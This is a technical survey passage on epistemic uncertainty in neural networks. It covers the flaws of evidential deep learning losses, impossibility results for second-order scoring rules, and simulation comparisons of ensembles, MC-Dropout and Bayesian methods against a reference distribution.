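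Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, sort the training losses for such networks into two kinds. Let $Q$ be the predicted second-order distribution, $y$ the label and $\ell$ an ordinary loss such as log loss. The inner loss averages the possible probabilities first and then scores the average. The outer loss scores each possible probability and then averages the scores:

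$$L_{\text{inner}} = \ell\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\theta],\, y\bigr) + \lambda R(Q), \qquad L_{\text{outer}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\bigl[\ell(\theta, y)\bigr] + \lambda R(Q)$$

The regulariser $R$ usually penalises distributions that are far from uniform, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Of the 16 published methods that Jürgens and colleagues list, ten use the outer loss, mostly for classification, and six use the inner loss, mostly for regression.

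Beta(1,1) and Beta(100,100) both predict 0.5, and without a regulariser they score as follows, whichever label occurs:

| Prediction | Inner log loss | Outer log loss | Inner Brier score | Outer Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Beta(100,100) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.251 |

The inner loss cannot tell the two apart because it depends only on the mean. The outer loss is lower for the more certain prediction. For the Brier score, the difference has a simple form:

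$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\bigl[(\theta - y)^2\bigr] = (\bar\theta - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The added term equals the epistemic part of the variance split described earlier. Training on the outer Brier score therefore penalizes a network for all the epistemic uncertainty it reports, and the penalty for a given amount of uncertainty does not depend on the number of training cases.

### The outer loss leads to a single point

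Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, studied the simplest case, a coin with an unknown probability of heads and no inputs. They set two requirements for a second-order loss. As the number of tosses grows, the uncertainty of the loss-minimising distribution should never rise on average and should fall at some stage. With unlimited tosses, the distribution should shrink to a single point at the true probability.

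They proved that the outer loss without a regulariser fails the first requirement whenever $\ell$ is convex, as log loss and the Brier score are. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of an average prediction is then no higher than the average loss of the predictions:

$$\ell(\bar\theta, y) \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\bigl[\ell(\theta, y)\bigr]$$

Replacing any spread-out distribution with a single point at its mean therefore never raises the loss. The point that minimises the loss is the observed share of heads. After a single toss that lands heads, the loss-minimising learner puts all its probability on the coin always landing heads.

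Jürgens and colleagues extended this result to networks with inputs and to regression and count data (their Theorem 3.3). They show that if the loss is convex and the network is flexible enough to output any second-order distribution at every training input, the outer loss is minimised by a network whose second-order distribution is concentrated on a single point for every training case. Their proof also uses Jensen's inequality, but a shorter argument works without convexity. The outer loss is an average of ordinary losses over $\theta$, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member, so putting all the weight on the $\theta$ with the lowest loss minimises it.

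A Beta distribution approaches a single point only as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ go to infinity, so training never reaches the minimum. In simulations by Jürgens and colleagues, both parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes over the data. The spread such a network predicts therefore depends on when its training stops.

### The inner loss leaves the spread undetermined

The inner loss favours neither certainty nor the right amount of uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues proved that, for Dirichlet and normal-inverse-gamma distributions, different parameters can give exactly the same prediction for the outcome (Theorem 3.2). For a Dirichlet distribution, the predicted probability of each class is its parameter's share of the total, which stays the same when all parameters double. The unregularised inner loss depends only on the prediction, so its minimum is not unique.

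In regression, the prediction is a bell-shaped Student's t distribution, whose three parameters cannot pin down the four numbers that the network outputs. Call those numbers $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The epistemic part of the variance is $\beta/((\alpha-1)\nu)$ and the aleatoric part is $\beta/(\alpha-1)$. With $\alpha = 2$ and the same $\gamma$ throughout, the following outputs all predict the same distribution for the outcome, with a variance of 2:

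| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

No amount of data can favour one row over another. The row a network learns depends on chance factors in training, such as its random starting weights.

Count data are an exception. For these, the second-order distribution is a Gamma distribution over the rate of a Poisson distribution, and each choice of parameters gives a different prediction. But training fits the Gamma distribution's spread to the variability of the counts, so the spread still does not measure how much the network has left to learn.

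### The regulariser sets the amount of uncertainty

Most evidential methods add a regulariser to prevent the collapse. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $Q$ to the uniform distribution. This divergence is zero when $Q$ is uniform and grows without limit as $Q$ shrinks to a point. Bengs and colleagues argued that the outer loss still fails their requirements if $\lambda$ is too large or too small.

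Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that both of those proofs contain an error. The proofs set the entropy of a single point to zero, but for a continuous distribution it is minus infinity. With this corrected, the claim about small $\lambda$ no longer holds, because any positive $\lambda$ gives a single point an infinite loss. The claim about large $\lambda$ becomes stronger and applies to every positive $\lambda$.

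Shen and colleagues derived the exact optimum for log loss. Let $\theta^*$ be the true probability of a "yes" for some input. Averaged over the labels, the regularised outer loss for that input is, up to a constant,

$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(Q \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{Beta}\bigl(1 + \tfrac{\theta^*}{\lambda},\ 1 + \tfrac{1-\theta^*}{\lambda}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The expected loss is lowest when $Q$ equals the Beta distribution in the formula. This is the posterior a Bayesian would reach from a uniform prior after seeing $1/\lambda$ labels for that input. The formula does not depend on the number of labels the network has actually seen. The result assumes unlimited data and a network that reaches the lowest possible loss.

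| $\lambda$ | Optimum if $\theta^* = 0.5$ | Standard deviation | Optimum if $\theta^* = 0.9$ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 0.25 | Beta(1.9, 1.1) | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.14 | Beta(10, 2) | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | Beta(51, 51) | 0.05 | Beta(91, 11) | 0.89 |

With unlimited data, the epistemic uncertainty should be zero in every row. The regulariser also distorts the ordinary prediction (last column). With $\lambda = 0.1$, even a perfectly trained network predicts 0.83 for an event that happens 90% of the time.

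Shen and colleagues checked the theory by training evidential networks on samples of increasing size. Accuracy on test data rose, but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

A simulation by Bengs and colleagues seems to contradict this. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a fair coin, the entropy of the best distribution fell from about 7.4 bits after 10 tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000. The simulation probably applied the penalty once to the whole dataset, whereas the loss in the paper applies it once per toss. The reported entropy is 8.19 bits both for 100 tosses with $\lambda = 1$ and for 1,000 tosses with $\lambda = 10$, which is what a single penalty would produce. With a penalty on every toss, the number of tosses would cancel out.

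The same formula shows when regularisation can work. For a coin tossed $N$ times, setting $\lambda = 1/N$ gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + heads and 1 + tails, which is the exact Bayesian answer from a uniform prior. Bengs and colleagues consider letting $\lambda$ shrink as data accumulate, but they object that this would control the learner's uncertainty from outside. A single $\lambda$ also can't suit every input to a network, because some inputs resemble thousands of training cases and others only a few.

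Jürgens and colleagues describe the regulariser as setting an "uncertainty budget". They proved that minimising a loss plus $\lambda R$ is equivalent to minimising the loss alone while keeping the total of $R$ over the training cases below some limit. With a uniform target, this limit sets a minimum on the total uncertainty the network reports. The outer loss does not reward uncertainty above that minimum, so $\lambda$ fixes the total.

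Their formal result compares the network's output with a reference distribution, the spread of predictions obtained by retraining on fresh datasets. For any data distribution, the two differ for some $\lambda$ and some input (Theorem 3.4), because a small enough $\lambda$ makes the budget too small. This result is weak because it does not rule out a good choice of $\lambda$. The exact formula from Shen and colleagues is more informative.

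Adding a regulariser to the inner loss makes the solution unique for Dirichlet distributions, but not more meaningful. The network outputs whichever distribution with the same mean is closest to uniform. For a coin known to be fair, that is Beta(1,1), which represents complete ignorance of the coin's bias.

### No other loss on single labels can do better

These results concern particular losses, so a cleverer loss might still work. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that none does. They ask for a second-order version of a proper scoring rule. Suppose a learner's true belief about $\theta$ is $Q$, but it reports $\hat Q$. Its expected loss is

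$$S(\hat Q, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\theta}\bigl[L(\hat Q, Y)\bigr]$$

The loss is strictly proper if reporting $\hat Q = Q$ always gives a lower expected loss than any other report.

A short argument shows that no such loss exists. For a yes-or-no outcome, the expected loss equals

$$S(\hat Q, Q) = \bar\theta_Q\, L(\hat Q, 1) + (1-\bar\theta_Q)\, L(\hat Q, 0)$$

where $\bar\theta_Q$ is the mean of $Q$. The true belief enters only through its mean. A learner that believes Beta(1,1) and one that believes Beta(100,100) therefore have the same expected loss for every possible report. If Beta(1,1) is the best report for the first learner, it is also the best for the second, so honesty cannot be the only best policy for both. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of $L$, and it works in the same way for more classes.

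The theorem that Bengs and colleagues published goes further and states that no loss in two groups is even weakly proper, which would only require an honest report to be among the best. In the first group, the loss is nearly continuous and falls exactly when the mean probability of the observed label rises. The second group includes losses with a strong pull towards the uniform distribution. The theorem is too strong as worded, because the inner Brier score belongs to the first group and is weakly proper. An honest report minimises it, but so does every other report with the same mean. This exception does not help evidential learning, which needs a loss that distinguishes between such reports.

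Bengs and colleagues argue that a network can't learn a second-order distribution the way it learns ordinary probabilities, because the necessary data don't exist. Ordinary training compares a predicted probability with labels drawn from the true probability. Learning a second-order distribution in the same way would require probabilities drawn from a true second-order distribution, but the true probability for a given input is a constant. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, which then influences the resulting uncertainty estimates.

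### Is a ranking enough?

Many uses of epistemic uncertainty need only a score that ranks less familiar inputs higher. Examples are out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, and active learning, which chooses which cases to label next. Jürgens and colleagues accept this point and suggest that it probably explains why evidential methods do well on such tasks. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, accepts the proofs and uses an evidential loss as a heuristic, with an entropy regulariser and early stopping to prevent the collapse.

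Other defenders see the behaviour as intended. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, write that the regulariser is meant to produce high uncertainty far from the training data, where it helps to prevent overconfident errors. They regard the criticism as separate from their own subject, the training of evidential networks. They found that when a network outputs no evidence for any class on a training case, the gradient vanishes and the network learns nothing from that case. One standard evidential model reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, nearly 40 points below an ordinary network.

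Shen and colleagues offer an explanation for the good rankings. At the optimum, the sum of the Dirichlet parameters is large for inputs like the training data and can be small elsewhere. An existing method for out-of-distribution detection trains an ordinary classifier to behave in almost the same way, without any second-order distribution. In Shen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, detection always improved as $\lambda$ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. A smaller $\lambda$ lowers the network's estimated uncertainty about familiar inputs, whether or not the network has learned more about them.

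The ranking defence is much weaker for inputs that resemble the training data. At the optimum for log loss, $\alpha+\beta$ equals $2 + 1/\lambda$ for every such input, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta) = \frac{\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta)}{3 + 1/\lambda}$$

The denominator is the same for all familiar inputs, so ranking them by epistemic variance is the same as ranking them by how close the prediction is to 0.5, which any ordinary classifier can do. Any further information must come from the network's failure to reach the optimum. Unless training includes examples of unfamiliar inputs, the training loss determines nothing about them, and the ranking depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

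An active-learning test in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the defenders modest support. The task was to predict ages in a dataset called APPA-REAL, and the figures are average test errors in years:

| How new cases were chosen | Evidential network | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.30 | 6.32 |
| By the model's own epistemic estimate | 6.22 | 6.09 |
| By the model's own total uncertainty | 6.17 | 6.14 |
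| By the true excess error of the current model | 6.15 | 6.12 |

The evidential network's epistemic estimate beat random choice, but by only about a third as much as the ensemble's did. The network's total uncertainty worked better than its epistemic estimate, so it gained nothing from separating the two kinds of uncertainty. For the ensemble, the epistemic estimate worked better than total uncertainty.

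### Ways around the proofs

The impossibility argument applies to losses that compare a second-order distribution with one label per input. It does not cover deep ensembles or Bayesian networks, which get their spread from several possible models. It also does not rule out a network learning a well-calibrated mean.

One remedy is to change the network's training target. Shen and colleagues trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then trained a single network to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits their predictions. This supplies the missing level, because the final network learns from probabilities instead of labels. Its estimated uncertainty fell as the data grew, and it was among the best methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs and its own errors, especially on CIFAR-100. But training the extra networks requires much of the computation that evidential learning was meant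 to avoid, and the final network can only imitate their disagreement, so it will have any blind spot they all share.

*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) also changes the target. It uses possibility theory, which grades how plausible each candidate is without requiring the grades to sum to one. The method derives a possibilistic counterpart of the Bayesian posterior, projects it onto the predictions and approximates the result with a Dirichlet distribution. This justifies the training objective more clearly, but it doesn't add information to single labels, so the spread must still depend partly on the assumptions behind the posterior.

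Collecting two independent labels per input does add information, as with the two doctors in the X-ray example. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are two yes-or-no labels for the same input, then

$$\mathbb{P}(Y_1 = 1, Y_2 = 1) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \bar\theta^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

so the expected loss can now depend on the variance as well as the mean.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. Their model predicts both labels and can use the first when predicting the second. If its prediction already matches the true probability, the first label should not change its prediction for the second. If the scan is clear but the model cannot read it, a first label of "cast" should raise its predicted probability that the second is also "cast" from 0.5 to 1. The size of this change measures the model's epistemic uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues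 proved that a model that uses the first label whenever it helps is second-order calibrated, which means that its estimates of its own errors are correct on average over the inputs it treats alike. The method outperformed existing techniques on ambiguous images, synthetic language and navigation tasks. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to more than two labels and call it higher-order calibration.

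*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) applies the same approach to regression, where the predicted covariance between the two answers measures epistemic uncertainty. It also points out that the vast majority of datasets have only one label per input. A model trained on such a dataset can estimate total uncertainty but cannot separate out the epistemic part without assumptions about how the data arose.

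Hoarau instead proposes a weaker criterion, epistemic calibration, which requires that among all cases given the same second-order distribution, the outcome's frequency match the distribution's mean. One label per case is enough to test this, and the test is stricter than ordinary calibration because it separates predictions with the same mean but different spreads. Hoarau proved that if a model passes, the spread contains no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides. But a model can pass while its epistemic estimate is badly wrong. For example, the X-ray ensemble with a shared blind spot passes even though its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero.

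## Simulations that compare epistemic uncertainty estimates with a known truth

Real datasets record outcomes but not the probabilities behind them. A patient's record shows whether a bone needed a cast, but not whether the chance beforehand was 50% or 90%. Researchers therefore usually judge epistemic uncertainty estimates by their usefulness for another task, such as flagging unfamiliar inputs. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) object in *Position* that these tasks mix several kinds of uncertainty, so a method can do well on them for reasons largely unrelated to the accuracy of its epistemic estimates. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true probability for every input, draws as many datasets as necessary from those probabilities, and compares the estimates with the truth.

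### The reference distribution

The yardstick for such comparisons is the reference distribution that Jürgens and colleagues proposed, which comes from retraining the same kind of network on many fresh datasets of the same size. If fresh data would move the prediction a long way, the prediction from any single dataset is uncertain. Jiménez and colleagues also vary the random seed $\gamma$, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training cases. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset and $\hat y$ for the prediction, the law of total variance splits the spread into two parts:

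$$\mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal{D},\gamma}(\hat y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{\gamma}(\hat y \mid \mathcal{D})\bigr]}_{\text{from seeds}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\hat y \mid \mathcal{D}]\bigr)}_{\text{from datasets}}$$

Suppose that three datasets and two seeds give these six predictions for one input:

| Dataset | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
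|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The seeds contribute a variance of 0.0004 and the datasets contribute 0.0067. Training any number of networks on dataset A alone captures only the variance from the seeds, about 6% of the total.

The reference distribution depends on the network's design, the loss and the training algorithm, as Jürgens and colleagues point out. It is therefore not the one true measure of epistemic uncertainty. It also measures only how much the predictions vary. If the true probability in the example is 0.95, all six predictions are too low, and the squared distance between their average and the truth is 0.053, more than seven times their variance. Researchers can also calculate this bias in a simulation, because they know the truth.

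### Evidential networks on a one-dimensional task

Jürgens and colleagues used the reference distribution to test evidential networks. They drew inputs $x$ uniformly from 0 to 0.5 and gave each a yes-or-no label. The true probability of a yes was $0.5 + 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.5 over this range. For training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 cases, they built the reference by training an ordinary small network on each of 100 fresh datasets. They then compared the reference's 95% intervals with those of evidential networks of the same design. The comparison covered inputs from 0 to 1, so half of the range contained no training data.

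Without a regulariser, networks trained on the outer loss gave intervals with almost no width, as the theorems predict. An entropy regulariser with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.01 widened the intervals, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. For this $\lambda$ and a true probability of 0.5, the formula for the optimum in the previous section gives a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.60. That interval is the same for any sample size, whereas the spread across fresh datasets generally narrows as the datasets grow.

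Jürgens and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5, but the average distance from the reference stayed fairly large, both inside and outside the range of the training data. Networks trained on the inner loss gave wider intervals in the plotted run, but another run on the same data could look very different.

In a regression version of the simulation, the true curve was $x^3$ and the noise had a variance of 9. The evidential networks' average predictions closely followed those of the reference, but their epistemic uncertainty estimates did not. An accurate prediction therefore does not indicate that its uncertainty estimate is accurate.

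### Bias that looks like noise

Jiménez and colleagues extended the comparison to deep ensembles and other methods. They simulated outcomes for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1 as

$$y = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, x^4)$$

Below $x = 0.4$, the curve goes through more than seven full waves and there is very little noise. Above 0.4, the curve falls smoothly but the noise is much larger. Only about 18 of 100 training cases fall below 0.4, far too few to trace seven waves. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore low below 0.4, where epistemic uncertainty should be high, and the reverse holds above 0.4.

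Each network in the ensemble predicts both a mean $\hat f(x)$ and a noise variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$. It trains on the log loss of a Gaussian distribution, which up to a constant is

$$\ell = \frac{(y - \hat f(x))^2}{2\hat\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{\log \hat\sigma^2(x)}{2}$$

For a given $\hat f$, the expected loss is lowest when $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the expected squared error, whatever the source of that error. If $f$ is the true curve and $\sigma^2$ the true noise variance, then

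$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \bigl(f(x) - \hat f(x)\bigr)^2$$

The learned noise variance includes the network's own error. At $x = 0.2$, for example, the true curve is at $-0.91$ and the noise variance is 0.0016. A network that smooths out the waves and predicts 0 there would learn a noise variance of about 0.83, some 500 times too large. If the members of an ensemble smooth out the waves in the same way, their predictions hardly differ, so the epistemic estimate is close to zero where the ensemble is most wrong.

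An ensemble of ten networks behaved this way. On the left, its aleatoric estimate was much too high and its epistemic estimate was low. With 100 training cases, its average deviation from the true curve was 0.147. Squared, that is 0.022, about three times its average epistemic variance of 0.007. With 500 cases, the average gap between estimated and true noise was about half as large, but the ensemble still overestimated the noise on the left.

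The formula assumes that $\hat f$ does not fit the noise in the training data. A network that memorised its training outcomes would have training errors near zero and learn too small a noise variance. Bias and overfitting therefore distort the aleatoric estimate in opposite directions, and a user who sees only the estimate cannot tell which has happened.

Leakage of this kind could partly explain why the two estimates often rise and fall together. Hoarau cites a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh as evidence that aleatoric and epistemic estimates are strongly correlated. A strong correlation means that one estimate adds little information to the other, but it does not prove that either is wrong. The true quantities can also rise together, because noisy outcomes make a curve harder to learn. The wave task is a better test because its true noise is lowest where the curve is hardest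 to learn.

### Variation that training on one dataset misses

Because the members of a deep ensemble usually share one dataset, even an infinitely large ensemble would estimate only the seeds' part of the variance. To measure what is missing, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. They compared the resulting reference with eight methods, including these:

- A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a different random sample of the available cases.
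- MC-Dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and MC-Dropout keeps doing so when the network is in use. The network processes each input many times, and the spread of its answers is the epistemic estimate.
- Bayesian neural networks have a probability distribution over their weights, which is too complex to compute exactly. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation replace it with a simpler one, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from it.

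They also ran the comparison on real data, 1.4 million New York taxi trips with 14 input variables, where the task was to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. Nobody can draw fresh datasets from the true distribution of taxi trips, so they divided the 1.2 million training trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The methods under test used only 1% of the training trips, so that their sample was about as large as one subset. The table gives average epistemic variances:

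| Method | Waves, 100 cases | Waves, 500 cases | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| MC-Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.013 | not tested |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0636 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.0055 |
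| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |

The deep ensemble's estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 simulated cases and about a third with 500. The estimate omits variation between datasets, but that probably explains only part of the gap. In the simulation, seeds contributed more variance than datasets at almost every input. If that also holds for the averages, seeds alone contributed more than 0.020 with 100 cases, about three times the ensemble's estimate. Differences in training may explain some of the rest, because the reference networks trained for 500 passes over the data and some of the ensembles trained for only 50 or 250.

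Resampling did not help the bootstrap ensemble, whose estimates were slightly lower than the deep ensemble's. A bootstrap sample contains only cases from the original dataset, so if none of those cases falls on a particular wave, no ensemble member will learn about that wave.

An epistemic estimate should also shrink as the amount of data grows. The reference variance fell by two thirds between 100 and 500 cases, but the MC-Dropout estimate hardly changed. The dropout rate, which the user sets, was 0.2 throughout. The evidential network's estimate matched the reference exactly at 500 cases, probably by chance, since it had risen from 0.003 while the reference fell.

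In the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, the average estimates from the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were far above the reference, although they write that the estimates of all the methods fall below it. With 100 cases, the Laplace estimate was about 100 times the reference variance. Their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds is therefore unsafe for these methods. They attribute the high estimates of some Bayesian methods to a failure to learn the underlying curve from little data.

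The taxi data fit the theory of deep ensembles better. Seeds contributed 0.0096 to the reference variance and datasets contributed 0.0033. The ensemble's estimate of 0.0083 was close to the seed contribution. Jiménez and colleagues report in one place that the ensemble fell short of the full reference on 70% of test trips, and in another that it did so on 80%. The shortfall was modest because each network trained on about 12,000 trips, enough to leave little variation between subsets.

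For taxi trips, the ensemble's average estimate of the noise variance was 0.1222, close to the 0.1218 treated as the true value, although the gap was larger where the model was least accurate. The 0.1218 came from five similar networks trained on all 1.2 million trips, so any bias that more data had not removed would have affected both numbers. The close match is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was right.

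### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau's criterion, epistemic calibration, requires $r_Q = \bar\theta$ for every second-order distribution $Q$ that a model gives, where $r_Q$ is the frequency of the outcome among cases that receive $Q$. Hoarau proves that this is equivalent to a statement about variance: on average, the squared distance between $r_Q$ and a probability $\theta$ drawn from $Q$ equals the variance of $\theta$. The true epistemic calibration error is the average gap between these two quantities:

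$$\mathrm{TECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\bigl[(r_Q - \theta)^2\bigr] - \mathrm{Var}(\theta)\,\Bigr|$$

This looks like a check on the size of the epistemic estimate, but the variance cancels out. The expected squared distance equals $(r_Q - \bar\theta)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$, so

$$\mathrm{TECE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(r_Q - \bar\theta)^2\bigr]$$

If an ensemble's average prediction is 0.5 and the outcome occurs in 60% of such cases, the squared calibration error is 0.01, whether its members all predict 0.5 or are split between 0 and 1. The spread of their predictions affects the error only by helping to determine which cases are grouped together.

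Two cases rarely receive exactly the same $Q$. Hoarau therefore clusters test cases on which the members make similar predictions and computes the expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) from the clusters. The estimate approaches the true error with more data, members and clusters. In one simulation with 10,000 test cases, it was most accurate with about 200 clusters.

The first tests used two overlapping Gaussian clouds of points, one for each class. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly epistemically calibrated. The best boundary between the two classes is a straight line, which is what logistic regression assumes. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did worst among the methods that fit the variance-based framework. Its error fell from 0.07 with ten training cases to 0.007 with more than 50.

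Hoarau then turned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "cat or not". Instead of the images themselves, the models received features from an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The neural networks among them had only two hidden layers. DropConnect, in the table below, resembles MC-Dropout but switches off individual connections instead of whole units.

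| Method | ECE across the ten tasks | EECE across the ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DropConnect | 0.01–0.03 | 0.00 |
| MC-Dropout | 0.01–0.02 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.01–0.04 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.03–0.07 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.01–0.19 | 0.00–0.24 |
| Random forest | 0.01–0.04 | 0.03–0.04 |

MC-Dropout and DropConnect did well on both measures. Bayesian logistic regression had an EECE of 0.00 on nine tasks and 0.24 on the tenth, "truck or not", so its poor average comes from a single task. The EECE is in squared units, so a value of 0.01 can correspond to a gap of 0.1 between prediction and frequency, which is large in tasks where only a tenth of the images belong to the class.

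The random forest's high EECE may partly be an artefact of the clustering. Miscalibration alone would produce an error of 0.04 only if the typical gap were 0.2, but the ordinary ECE was at most 0.04. When cases with somewhat different predictions share a cluster, averaging each tree's predictions over the cluster removes some of the disagreement between trees. The model's reported variance still includes that disagreement, so the two quantities being compared differ even if the forest is calibrated. This effect is probably large for forests because individual trees give erratic predictions.

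### Why the two sets of results are compatible

MC-Dropout did fairly well on Hoarau's measure, but its estimates in the wave task were too low and barely changed with more data. These findings are compatible because the two studies measure different things. Jiménez and colleagues measure how far a prediction for a particular input is from the truth, and how much it would change with fresh data. Hoarau measures whether predictions match frequencies, averaged over all the cases that a model treats alike.

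The X-ray ensemble with a shared blind spot passes Hoarau's test even though each of its predictions is wrong by 0.5. A model that output 0.1 for every image in the CIFAR-10 tasks would also pass, because each class makes up a tenth of the images.

Hoarau calls the two lines of work complementary and notes that Jiménez and colleagues define bias relative to the true probability for each input. A low EECE is useful to someone who needs predictions that are right on average within groups, but it does not show how much a model would improve with more data, which a researcher would want to know before collecting more.

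### Testing whether a set of predictions can contain the truth

An ensemble's predictions can also be treated as a set of candidates, without assigning a probability to each candidate. The credal set contains every weighted average of the members' predictions. If two members predict 0.3 and 0.6, it contains every probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The set is valid if it contains the true probability for every input. One label per input isn't enough to check this directly.

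Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, test a weaker condition. If the set is valid, some weighted average of its members is calibrated, so a set without a calibrated average must be invalid. An earlier test, in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022), looked for a single set of weights for all inputs. The new test lets the weights vary with the input, since one member may be better calibrated on one kind of input and another member elsewhere. It has three steps:

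1. A small network learns the weights on one set of labelled cases, by minimising a proper loss plus a measure of calibration error.
2. The researchers compute the calibration error of the weighted prediction on separate test cases.
3. They simulate labels from the weighted prediction itself, which shows how large the measured error would be by chance if the prediction were calibrated. They reject the set if the real error exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

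In simulations with 400 test cases, the new test wrongly rejected valid sets at close to the intended rate, though sometimes slightly more often. The earlier test wrongly rejected them less often than intended. In two-class problems, both tests almost always detected when the truth lay outside the set, except when they used one noisy measure of calibration error.

On real images, the test result often depended on how the researchers measured calibration error. They tested deep ensembles and MC-Dropout networks of two designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using one measure based on log loss and another based on the Brier score. The results from the two measures agreed for all six models on CIFAR-10 but for only two of the six on CIFAR-100. For a ResNet ensemble on CIFAR-100, the p-value was 1.00 with the log-loss measure and 0.00 with the Brier-score measure.

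Passing the test is weak evidence of a good epistemic estimate. One MC-Dropout network passed with both measures on CIFAR-10 even though only 51% of its answers were right. Wide sets also pass easily. If one member always outputs 0 and another always outputs 1, their set contains every possible probability, so it is always valid but uninformative.

### Larger networks

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that estimates of epistemic uncertainty fell as networks grew. Bayesian reasoning suggests they should rise, because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten networks, and separately MC-Dropout networks, varying the network width and the number of training images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, wider networks had lower epistemic estimates. On CIFAR-10, the estimates were lowest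 for large networks trained on few images, where they should have been highest. Accuracy did not fall as the networks grew.

This affected how well the CIFAR-10 networks' epistemic estimates picked out photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. For large networks, the estimates worked well after training on many images but did worse than random guessing after training on few.

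Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests as an explanation that a wide network may average over many internal parts and so hide their disagreement, much as an ensemble does. Averaging the predictions of $M$ independent networks divides their variance by $M$, so two ensembles of 12 networks disagree much less than two single networks do. When Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into ever larger groups, the groups disagreed less with each other and became slightly worse at detecting house numbers.

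Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement in a single wide MNIST network by training masks that select parts of it, which produced ten smaller networks. Their disagreement was close to that of ten separately trained networks. However, the masks were trained to differ from each other, so some disagreement was expected, and Kirsch acknowledges that the result does not prove the explanation. In the MNIST experiments, wider networks had lower epistemic estimates but were slightly better at detecting pictures of clothing, so an estimate can still rank inputs well as it shrinks.

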